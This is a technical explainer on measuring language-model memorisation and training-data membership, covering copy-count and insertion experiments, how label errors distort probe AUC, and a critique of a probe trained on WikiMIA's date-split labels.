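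If the gap came from memorization, it should be larger for sentences with more copies. But in the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, it was about the same for sentences with a few copies as for those with hundreds. Nik Khah concludes that the gap reflects word choice. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and a model trained on a lot of English gives this a higher probability than "rather a week", whether or not it memorized any of her sentence.

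A test that only had to identify the original sentence in each pair would be right more than 90% of the time. It would look like an excellent membership detector, even though it worked equally well on sentences with hardly any copies. Anyone who makes non-members by altering members has this problem.

It also casts doubt on the AUC of 0.60 for ordinary sentences, since most of the non-members were altered sentences and the alterations alone raised their loss. Thirteen of the non-members were real sentences from the novels with no exact match in the corpus. Their median loss was 3.64, lower than the members' 4.23. Thirteen sentences are too few to conclude much, but they provide no evidence that training on the members lowered their loss.

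### Where the copy-count study is weakest

The study has one author and covers only short sentences from six English novels and twelve famous lines. The largest models have 13 billion parameters, and Nik Khah ran them at reduced numerical precision to fit them on his hardware. The reduced precision adds noise to the loss, which could hide a weak effect.

Some of his own results suggest that larger models behave differently. For the famous lines, the gap between the original and altered versions grew from 0.55 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. The lines were the same for every model, so fame alone can't explain the growth. Memory of the famous lines is a better explanation than a larger model's better sense of which word fits, because the gap grew less for the mid-book sentences.

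When Nik Khah combined the ordinary and famous sentences, the gap in the 13-billion-parameter model also increased with the number of copies, with a correlation of 0.21, while the correlations for the two smaller models were near zero. Among the mid-book sentences alone, the 13-billion-parameter model's gap rose from 0.33 for those with 1 to 9 copies to 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, although the margins of error overlap. Nik Khah calls this the first crack in his own argument. The evidence is thin, but it fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise more, so we shouldn't assume that a thousand copies is the threshold for every model.

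### Inserting documents by coin toss

Researchers can remove the link between a text's fame and its number of copies by choosing at random which texts to add to the training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated its 50-billion-token mid-training stage, which follows about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random.

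The Allen Institute for AI had already released a model from the same starting point, trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues used this model as a twin. For each document d, they calculated

gain(d) = loss(d; twin) − loss(d; new model),

then subtracted the gain of the document left out of the pair from the gain of the one they had inserted. This removes any improvement that the two documents share.

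Among 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not trained on before, inserting a document once lowered its loss by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. That makes each token only about 2% more probable, but the inserted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs. One copy is therefore enough to leave a trace on average. Whether anyone can detect it in a particular document depends on what they can compare the model with:

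| Comparison | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| None (plain loss) | 0.519 |
| The model before mid-training | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the twin's data in another order | 0.745 |
| The twin | 0.767 |

This agrees with Nik Khah's result for ordinary sentences, where exposure had some effect but plain loss hardly revealed it. Even with the twin, which outsiders normally lack, the test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. A whole collection is much easier to detect than a single document. With the twin and suitable non-members, 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents were in the training data.

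Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers several times:

| Copies inserted | Average reduction in loss (nats per token) | Caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The reduction was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies and reached 0.73 at 32 copies. The detection rates are less certain because each repeated group had about 100 pairs or fewer, so the threshold depended on one or two documents.

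This is compatible with Nik Khah's finding that hundreds of copies make no difference, because the detection rates in the table rely on the twin, which removes most of the natural variation between documents. The papers are also much longer than Nik Khah's sentences. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of a long paper, the AUC was 0.587, compared with 0.726 for the first 4,096 tokens.

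The copies were also packed much more closely together. Detecting most papers took four to eight copies in 50 billion tokens, which is the same density as roughly 320 to 640 copies over the full 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. That isn't far below the thousand or so in Nik Khah's study, but the conversion is rough because the texts and tests differ and the new copies came late in training.

A model's loss on a text can fall even if the model never saw that text. In the same experiment, the new model's loss was also lower on arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, by an average of 0.042 nats per token, nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper once. About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the model had probably become better at predicting such papers in general. When the team compared 13 of the papers they never inserted with posts from Stack Exchange, the test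 wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time.

### Does fame matter apart from copies?

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data with texts inserted at random up to 256 times. They first removed existing copies from the data, so the number of insertions was a good measure of how many exact copies a model saw. Membership tests on the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, worked better as the number of copies increased. Because the number of copies was random, the fame of the texts can't explain the improvement. This is close to one of the experiments that Nik Khah proposed to avoid the dilemma he described.

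Wei and colleagues also compared how well models memorised passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference and the 8-billion-parameter models only a slight one, although the researchers had expected the popular books to be memorised better because other web pages discuss them more. This suggests that the number of copies matters more than a book's fame. However, the passages were short samples, and few would be as widely quoted as the opening line of *Moby-Dick*, so the comparison doesn't settle what happened with Nik Khah's famous lines.

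### Guessed or recalled

Checking whether a model can reproduce a text, instead of measuring its loss, can cause the opposite error. A model can continue some texts, such as the Roman numerals mentioned earlier, without having retained them.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could complete the same passages without training on the corpus they came from, using GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on that corpus. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. So roughly one in seven of the passages that GPT-Neo completed might have been predictable without training on the corpus. This share depends heavily on the sample, in which heavily copied passages were far more common than in the corpus as a whole.

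In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) looked inside Pythia models for the difference between guessing a passage and recalling it. They used passages where a model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They classed a passage as guessed if it continued a counting or repeating pattern, or if about half of the continuation appeared in the opening, by a standard measure of overlap. They classed the rest as recalled.

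Two of their examples show the distinction. One is a passage of drawing code, with two copies in the training data, in which each line repeats the last with the numbers increased by one. The model can complete it by continuing the count. The other comes from a news article about the Germanwings pilot and has 783 copies. The rest of that passage can't be predicted from its opening, so the model must have retained the wording.

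To test whether these categories correspond to anything in the model, the team trained small image-recognition networks on its attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. The networks classified each passage as guessed, recalled or not reproduced. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 89.0% for the worst of the three categories. An older scheme, from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, has four categories, including one for passages that the model reproduces even though they have few copies and no obvious pattern. The worst F1 score for that scheme was 64.7%. Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but the gap is still wide after adjusting for chance, at about 84% to 53%.

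Dentan and colleagues infer that memorising a passage from only a few copies may be an illusion. Many such passages have a pattern that the older scheme's rules missed. One example is a software build file with five copies, whose lines all have nearly the same form.

The evidence for this stronger claim is weaker. If the networks can't distinguish rarely copied passages from the rest, the model may be recalling both in the same way. A passage with few exact copies may also have many near-duplicates, in which case the model did memorise it, but from more exposure than the count suggests. All the experiments use Pythia models and look only at attention, which is one part of the model. Still, the distinction is useful for anyone who treats reproduction as proof of memorisation.

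### Recording a count instead of yes or no

Where the training data is public, a researcher can replace the label "member" with the number of exact copies. For the paragraph about the road bridge, the label might be "three copies in the main pretraining corpus". The researcher could then sample texts from bands of copy counts, as Carlini and colleagues did, and check whether the model's behaviour changes between bands. If the bands contain similar kinds of text, a trend across them would be better evidence that the measurement reflects exposure than a single difference between members and non-members.

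But the effect of a given number of copies can vary between models. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger sets memorised them less on nearly every task. Their 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than their 1-billion-parameter models from the same number of copies.

It also matters when the copies occur in training. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, a model given all its copies in the first quarter of training had not memorised the texts by the end. A model given them in the last quarter memorised more than one given them throughout. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early in mid-training lost about four-fifths of their initial effect by the end, while the latest ones lost less than a fifth. But the early documents had a much larger initial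 effect, because training makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model as it goes on. The two differences almost cancelled out, so early and late documents ended up about equally detectable. Banaei and colleagues warn that a different training schedule could change this.

The number of copies needed also depends on how a researcher measures retention. For Wikipedia passages in one of Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, a difference in loss appeared at four copies, but the model began to reproduce the text only at 16.

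A count of exact copies also leaves out paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained models on many rewordings of invented biographies instead of identical copies. When given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied personal details more accurately than the model trained on identical copies, at least for the most repeated biographies. But models trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the originals.

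Even if we know how many times a whole document appeared in the training data, we can't tell from that which of its facts the model retained. Models memorised the occupations, email addresses and ID numbers in the same biographies to different degrees, although every fact in a biography had appeared equally often.

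## What do wrong labels do to a probe's training and its score?

Random errors in membership labels partly average out when a probe trains on many examples. If the errors follow a text's date, topic or fame, the probe can learn to detect those properties rather than membership and still score very well against the labels.

An error here is a label that disagrees with how the model answered, even if the label is correct about the training data. Let

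a = the share of labelled members whose answers were not memory-based,

b = the share of labelled non-members whose answers were memory-based.

The second share can be above zero because a model can learn the date of a bridge from texts other than the one in the prompt. Take an invented set of 1,000 answers, each to a question about a document in the prompt:

| | Memory-based | Not memory-based | Total |
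| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled member | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Labelled non-member | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Here a = 350/500 = 0.7 and b = 100/500 = 0.2.

### How random errors shrink a score

Write A for the true AUC, which compares memory-based answers with the rest. The AUC against the labels compares members with non-members instead, and a tie counts as half in both. Any pair of a member and a non-member falls into one of four cases:

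| Member's answer | Non-member's answer | Share of pairs | Chance that the member scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory-based | Not memory-based | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Memory-based | Memory-based | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| Not memory-based | Not memory-based | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| Not memory-based | Memory-based | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

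measured AUC = A · [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] + ab + [(1 − a)b + a(1 − b)]/2,

which simplifies to

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) · true AUC + (a + b)/2.

In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove this formula for any scoring method. The formula requires that, given the truth about an answer, the score does not depend on the label. The last column of the table assumes this condition holds. A probe meets it if its scores for memory-based answers follow the same distribution for members and non-members, and likewise for the other answers.

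Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) · (true AUC − 0.5).

Random label errors multiply a probe's margin above chance by 1 − a − b, which equals the share of members answered from memory minus the share of non-members answered from memory. Here that is 30% − 20%, or 10%.

A perfect detector of memory use would therefore score 0.1 × 1 + 0.45 = 0.55 against these labels. Counting pairs gives the same result. Of the 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs, the detector ranks 150 × 400 = 60,000 in the same order as the labels and 350 × 100 = 35,000 in the opposite order. The other 155,000 are ties, which each count as half, so the AUC is (60,000 + 77,500)/250,000 = 0.55.

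A probe with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.53. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about 0.018, so a researcher could mistake this probe for a useless one. Measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate doesn't help. At a 1% false-positive rate against the labels, the perfect detector would catch 1.5% of members, compared with 1% for guessing.

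### What random errors cost in training

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies training under the same kind of random error, but describes it starting from the true label. Each label has a fixed chance of being flipped, which depends only on its true value. In the example, 100 of the 250 memory-based answers are labeled "non-member", a flip rate of 40%, and 350 of the 750 other answers are labeled "member", a flip rate of about 47%.

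With unlimited data, an ideal classifier would learn these proportions. It would give a 60% probability of "member" to an answer that certainly came from memory and 47% to one that certainly did not. The probabilities would fall in a narrow range, but answers from memory would still rank higher.

However, the usual cutoff of 50% is now wrong. An answer with a true probability p of being memory-based gets the label "member" with probability 0.467 + 0.133p, which passes 50% at p = 0.25, so the classifier would report memory use whenever it was at least 25% likely. Natarajan and colleagues show that, under this kind of noise, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its threshold. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to astronomy, likewise concludes that finding the threshold is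 the only difficulty. Researchers who need only a ranking don't have to find the threshold.

The other cost is data. Take a simple linear probe that uses the direction from the average activation of non-members to the average activation of members. Let m₁ be the average activation for memory-based answers and m₀ the average for the rest. Under random errors, the difference between the two labelled groups is

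[(1 − a)m₁ + a·m₀] − [b·m₁ + (1 − b)m₀] = (1 − a − b)(m₁ − m₀).

The direction is correct, but in the example the difference is only a tenth as large. The sampling error in the averages stays about the same, so the researcher needs roughly 100 times as many examples to find the direction equally well. Menon and colleagues' guarantee for AUC weakens similarly, in proportion to 1/(1 − a − b).

Menon and colleagues found that a classifier can rank examples almost as well when some of its training labels are wrong. They flipped training labels at random and tested the resulting classifiers on correct labels. With 20% of positives and 40% of negatives flipped, the AUC fell only from 0.975 to 0.951 on a spam dataset and from 0.991 to 0.988 on a dataset of handwritten digits. Their flip rates were lower than those in the invented example, and they used small neural networks, which can fit more patterns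 than a linear probe.

Linear probes have less protection. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) cites Long and Servedio's result that purely random label flips can reduce a linear classifier to little better than guessing if it minimises a standard convex loss. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, uses such a loss. Long and Servedio built their data to cause this failure, so their result doesn't predict how an ordinary probe will perform.

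### When the errors follow the text

Suppose the 500 members are all old texts and the 500 non-members are all new. A probe that detects only a text's date matches the labels exactly, so its AUC against them is 1.00.

To find its true AUC, we compare the 250 memory-based answers with the 750 others, which makes 187,500 pairs:

| Memory-based answer | Other answer | Pairs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
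| Old text | New text | 150 × 400 = 60,000 | Right order |
| Old text | Old text | 150 × 350 = 52,500 | Tie |
| New text | New text | 100 × 400 = 40,000 | Tie |
| New text | Old text | 100 × 350 = 35,000 | Wrong order |

The true AUC is (60,000 + 92,500/2)/187,500, or about 0.57. It exceeds 0.5 only because members' answers came from memory somewhat more often than non-members'. The formula instead gives (1.00 − 0.45)/0.1 = 5.5, which is impossible for an AUC. The formula fails because the date probe's score depends entirely on the label, even among answers that all came from memory.

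A probe that ignores dates and detects membership itself perfectly would also score 1.00 against the labels and 0.57 against the truth.

Training strongly favours either of these probes over a detector of memory use. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 nats per label. A perfect detector of memory use predicts the labels so poorly that it could reduce this only to about 0.686, while the date probe could reduce it nearly to zero. If the activations contain both signals, using the date can reduce the loss about 100 times as much as using the memory signal.

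Suppose the shortcut is a cue in the text that matches the label for only 60% of texts labeled as members and 60% of those labeled as non-members. A probe using this cue has an AUC of 0.60 against the labels, higher than the perfect detector's, although its true AUC is 0.51.

Many theoretical papers study label errors that depend on the text, and some of these errors are harmless. Menon and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that errors can leave the ranking correct if they are concentrated on the most uncertain cases and some further conditions hold. Human annotators often make errors of this kind. Membership label errors don't follow this pattern, since an old article whose effect on the model has faded gets the same label as one the model can reproduce verbatim.

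Their proof also assumes that the two flip rates add up to less than one for every text, which guarantees that each label contains some information about the truth. Labels based on dates break this assumption for every text. An old text is labeled "member" whether or not the answer came from memory, so the flip rate is 0 for a memory-based answer and 1 for any other answer, and the two rates add up to exactly one. For a new text, the rates are 1 and 0. Once we know the date, the label gives no further information about memory use.

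*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) explains why more data can't repair this. If the best guess for the noisy label is also the best guess for the truth, noise only slows learning, but if the two guesses differ, some error can remain at any sample size. In the example, only 30% of the answers for old texts came from memory, so a classifier that knows only the date should guess "not memory-based" for them, but the labels train it to guess the opposite. It ends up wrong on 350 old texts and 100 new ones, an error rate of 45%, while always guessing "not memory-based" would be wrong only 25% of the time.

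Im and Grigas (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. One part of their bound on the extra error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but another part is proportional to the noise and doesn't shrink with more examples. They also prove that no method can eliminate this error in general without some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that every probe trained on noisy labels fails.

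Zhu and colleagues also show that training as if the labels were correct is close to the best possible approach in the worst case. A linear classifier trained this way on features from a pretrained network, a setup that resembles a linear probe, achieved state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-N, an image benchmark with human labelling errors. But the approach works well only if the most likely label for each kind of input is usually correct, and in the example it is wrong for half the texts.

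Cross-validation doesn't help either. It repeatedly trains the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest, but the date predicts the label equally well in every part, so the date probe would score 1.00 each time. Adding more texts labelled the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around a misleading score.

Topic and fame cause the same problem. For example, on the set of book excerpts whose members ChatGPT had memorised, a probe could score well by recognising famous books. It could then fail on an obscure report that the model had learned from many copies.

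A low score against membership labels therefore doesn't prove that a probe fails, nor does a high score prove that it works. A high score can even be evidence against a probe. If a probe's output is related to the label only through memory use, its AUC can't exceed 1 − (a + b)/2. When a is 0.7 and b is 0.2, that limit is 0.55, so a researcher who knew both values could conclude that a probe with a measured AUC of 0.85 was detecting something other than memory use.

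### Which checks can detect which faults

Researchers have several ways to check a probe. Here is how they would work on the date probe and on the perfect membership detector:

| Check | Fault it can detect | Catches the date probe? | Catches the membership detector? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | Overfitting that inflates the test score | No | No |
| Control task | A probe flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels | No | No |
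| Blind baseline | Labels that the text alone can predict | Yes | No, if the sets match |
| Transfer to a matched set | Reliance on a difference that the new set lacks | Yes | No |

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the texts and repeats the whole procedure. The probe then has nothing to learn, so its AUC should be about 0.5. A higher score suggests a fault in the procedure, such as testing the probe on its own training examples or choosing the best of many layers by its test score. Yu and colleagues report that their AUC fell to 0.50 ± 0.05. The date probe's score would also fall, because shuffling breaks the link between label and date as well as any link between label and memory.

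A more restricted shuffle can test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning, called patching, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

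The equivalent for membership would be to shuffle labels only among texts from the same year. If all texts from the same year have the same label, this shuffle changes nothing, and the control probe does just as well as the real one. No analysis of that dataset can separate membership from date. Researchers can also use this test only for shortcuts they already suspect.

**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe finds information in the activations or is flexible enough to learn almost any labelling. They worked with probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They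 call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was only slightly better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

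High selectivity shows that the activations contain something that predicts the label, which may not be the property the label is meant to represent. With membership labels, a linear probe that detects dates could be highly selective, because it uses a real pattern in the activations and needs little capacity to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, which is too strong a conclusion for membership labels.

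*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. The control task also needs items that recur. If each passage appears only once, a probe can't apply the random labels it has learned to new passages, and the control amounts to shuffling labels. A researcher with many excerpts from each book could instead give each book a random label. A probe that then did well on held-out excerpts from the same books would be recognising the books.

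**Blind baselines.** On the date-split sets described earlier, blind classifiers separated members from non-members almost perfectly. In the invented example, a classifier that read only the dates would score 1.00, as high as the date probe. But a blind score near 0.5 gives no information about a or b, because even on perfectly matched sets, most of the members' answers could have come from the prompt.

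**Transfer to a matched set.** The researcher trains the probe on the original data and tests it on members and non-members with similar dates, topics and style. The date probe would fall to about 0.5. But if a and b were the same as before, a perfect detector of memory use would score only 0.55, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.53. The researcher would need about 1,500 texts in each group for an 80% chance of telling 0.53 from guessing. A smaller test could show that the original score came mostly from a shortcut, but not that the probe contained no information about memory. The score could also fall because the new texts differ in length or source.

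The perfect membership detector would pass all four checks on matched sets, because it doesn't overfit or rely on a shortcut and it detects exactly what the labels record. But its true AUC for detecting memory use would still be 0.57, and the researcher could find this out only by testing it on answers whose source was known.

### Why standard corrections don't help here

Statisticians can correct for random label errors if they know how common the errors are. Natarajan and colleagues adjust the training loss so that it equals, on average, the loss the true labels would give. Let L₁ be the probe's loss if the answer was memory-based and L₀ its loss if it was not. With the flip rates in the example, the adjusted losses are:

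- labelled member: 4L₁ − 3L₀
- labelled non-member: 4.5L₀ − 3.5L₁

For a memory-based answer, which has the label "member" 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × (4L₁ − 3L₀) + 0.4 × (4.5L₀ − 3.5L₁) = L₁, as it should be. But the large multipliers make the result sensitive to chance, and they depend on the flip rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most corrections need these rates and calls this the bottleneck in practice. It proposes a method that doesn't need them, but Im and Grigas class that method among those for noise that depends only on the true label.

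Nobody has measured these rates for membership labels. Measuring them would require taking a sample of members and non-members and determining whether each answer came from memory. The rates would also vary with the model, the documents and the prompt wording, so figures from one experiment might not apply to another.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the flip rates from the noisy labels themselves. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, and Menon and colleagues independently proposed using the most extreme probabilities that a classifier assigns. In the example, if the errors are random, the ideal classifier's probability of "member" always stays between 47% and 60%. If some answers certainly came from memory and others certainly did not, the upper limit gives a flip rate of 100% − 60% = 40% for memory-based answers, and the lower limit gives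 a flip rate of 47% for the rest.

This method fails when labels are based on dates. The date predicts every label, so the classifier's probabilities run from 0% to 100% and both estimated flip rates are zero, even though 450 of the 1,000 labels are wrong about memory. Tuning the rates by cross-validation on the same labels would have the same bias. Menon and colleagues also warn against using linear logistic regression for these estimates, even when errors are random, because its probabilities can approach 100% however noisy the labels are.

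*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the highest AUC any classifier could achieve, and can do so even from corrupted labels. It uses soft labels, which give a probability instead of a yes or no. But the paper acknowledges that its model doesn't cover errors that depend on the text in arbitrary ways.

A researcher could instead find the source of some answers by other means and use them to estimate a and b. But when 1 − a − b is small, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the corrected AUC. A measured AUC of 0.54 implies a true AUC of 0.90 if 1 − a − b is 0.1, but only 0.70 if it is 0.2. To estimate a value of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02, the researcher would need over 900 answers of known source in each group. With that many, it would be simpler to score the probe on them directly.

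## What happened when a probe trained on membership labels was used to study reliance on memory?

Yu and colleagues wanted to study when a language model answers from memory even though the right document is in its prompt. They trained probes on membership labels, mostly from WikiMIA, the benchmark of old and new Wikipedia articles. The probes scored far above chance, but every member in WikiMIA is older than every non-member, so the scores alone can't show whether the probes detected membership, let alone reliance on memory.

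### Comparing the model with and without the document

The method takes its name, Computational Reality Monitoring, from psychology, where reality monitoring is the ability to tell a memory of something seen from a memory of something imagined. Yu and colleagues look for a similar difference inside a language model. For each passage, they:

1. put the passage in the prompt with a request to continue it, and record the hidden state at the last token in each layer;
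2. make the same request without supplying the passage as context, and record the hidden states again;
3. subtract the second set of hidden states from the first;
4. reduce each layer's difference to a single number.

For one layer, that number is

shift = v · (h_with − h_without),

where v is a direction of length 1. In two dimensions, if the hidden state is (3, 1) with the passage and (1, 2) without it, the difference is (2, −1). Projecting this on the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. Real hidden states are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

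To choose the direction for each layer, the team took 100 of the passages and found the line along which the differences varied most, known as the first principal component. This step uses no membership labels. They kept between 10 and 23 layers per model, which turns each passage into a list of 10 to 23 numbers, and trained a logistic regression to predict the membership label from that list. (They also measured how much the model's outputs differed between the two prompts, but leaving those measurements out never changed the AUC by more than 0.023.)

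The subtraction removes much of what the two prompts share, such as the wording of the request, and leaves the effect of the passage. That effect may include a trace of having trained on the passage, but it also includes everything else about the passage that changes the hidden state, such as its subject, its style and the years it mentions.

### The scores, and two versions of them

The team tested nine models on 250 WikiMIA passages of 128 tokens, half of which were members. They compared the probe with three likelihood tests: plain loss, the compression test and Min-K%. They also trained a simpler probe on the model's last-layer state after the model had processed the passage alone, with no request and no subtraction. The last column below comes from a second run, which covered six of the models.

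| Model | Best likelihood test | Passage alone | Main probe | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.565 | 0.832 | 0.778 | 0.957 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.575 | 0.812 | 0.708 | 0.828 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.575 | 0.732 | 0.869 | 0.825 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.596 | 0.718 | 0.799 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.583 | 0.732 | 0.784 | not run |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.579 | 0.739 | 0.869 | 0.969 |
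| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.562 | 0.773 | 0.840 | not run |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.567 | 0.775 | 0.951 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.550 | 0.743 | 0.923 | not run |

The main probe scored between 0.71 and 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the likelihood tests. Yu and colleagues conclude that members and non-members differ clearly in the model's hidden states but barely in its outputs.

The passage-alone probe also did well, and it beat the main probe on both Llama models. Much of the difference between the two groups can therefore be detected without comparing two prompts. The passage-alone probe's results may understate how much, because it had to fit thousands of numbers per passage with only 250 examples.

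The second run's results nearly match the main ones for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct but not for Llama 3.1 8B, although Yu and colleagues say that they match. Llama's result rose from 0.778 to 0.957, which is outside the 95% interval around the first figure (0.741 to 0.838). The second run seems to have used every layer of the model, which might explain the gap, but one table lists 32 layers for the 0.957 result and another lists 11.

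This discrepancy affects their conclusions. They rank the three families with Qwen first and Llama last based on the main results, but Llama 3.1 8B comes second of six models in the second run. Switching the task from continuing a passage to summarising it also had inconsistent effects. The switch lowered Mistral 7B's AUC from 0.869 to 0.744 in a pilot but raised it from 0.825 to 0.902 in the larger experiment.

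The team then tested three of the models on two other benchmarks. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, the probe scored between 0.84 and 0.97 when the task was continuing the text and up to 0.98 when it was answering a question about the text. On the Wikipedia part of MIMIR, a benchmark that takes both groups from the Pile, the probe scored between 0.485 and 0.552.

### The case for a trace of training

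Yu and colleagues argue that their probe detects the effects of training on a passage, and they ran several controls to rule out other explanations. The AUC fell to 0.50 when they shuffled the labels. Changing the wording of the prompt hardly mattered, with a standard deviation below 0.02 across four templates. The probe also worked when they asked for a summary or an answer to a question, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.97.

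The team's most relevant control was for topic. If members were mostly about sport and non-members mostly about politics, a probe could score well without detecting any trace of training. So the team matched each member to the non-member closest in meaning, using embeddings from a separate model. Average similarity within pairs was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for random pairs. With matched pairs, the probe's AUC fell by 0.058 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.004 on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, and rose by 0.020 on Mistral 7B.

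This control can detect when a measure relies on topic. A classifier that used only the length of each layer's difference vector, not its direction, scored 0.929 on Mistral 7B with the original non-members but only 0.580 with the matched ones. The directional probe passed the test that this similar classifier failed, which is evidence against a simple topic explanation.

The team also tried to show that particular layers carry the information. They added random noise to the hidden states in a group of layers, in proportion to the layers' natural variation, and measured how far the probe's AUC fell:

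| Model | Layers with noise | Change in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 only | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 to 31 | −0.021 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 14 to 22 | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 19 to 23 | −0.032 to −0.054 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 4 to 8 | −0.39 to −0.41 |

Yu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that these layers help carry membership information, and that Llama spreads it over several layers. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Noise in roughly the first eight layers lowered the AUC by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models, presumably because all later layers depend on them, and Qwen's layers 4 to 8 are among those early layers. The drop of 0.021 for Llama is about as large as the AUC's standard deviation across the five test portions, and noise in one of Llama's other layers raised the AUC by 0.013. The experiment also measures how well a classifier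 predicts the labels, not how the model answers. If the probe were detecting dates, noise that obscured the date information would lower its AUC too.

The paper acknowledges that the probe does not certify which source the model used for any individual answer, and that membership may be correlated with some other variable that causes the difference in hidden states. These caveats make its claim more modest than its subtitle, *Detecting When Language Models Rely on Memory Rather Than Retrieved Context*.

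The team also built a prototype that flags requests with unusual shifts. They tested it on 100 requests, 50 of them with member passages. It flagged only 12 requests, so it missed at least 38 of the 50 with member passages.

### Why the controls leave the date in place

The objections below come from comparing the team's figures with one another and with the benchmarks' documentation, not from a published critique. Only rerunning the experiment could confirm them.

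None of the controls removes the difference in date. A date detector would also fall to 0.50 on shuffled labels. The prompts and tasks varied, but the labels still separated old articles from new ones.

For the topic control, the team drew the matched non-members from the same pool as before, which contains only newer articles. An article about a 2014 election might be matched with one about a 2023 election. The topic would be the same, but the years in the text would still reveal the label.

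Yu and colleagues don't report a blind baseline, which would have tested for this directly. They argue against surface explanations by pointing out that their output measurements scored only 0.58 on average. Those measurements compare what the model produces with and without the passage, so a low score doesn't show that the passages themselves are alike. The likelihood tests can't show this either, since Meeus and colleagues' word-counting classifier separated WikiMIA's two groups far better than any likelihood test.

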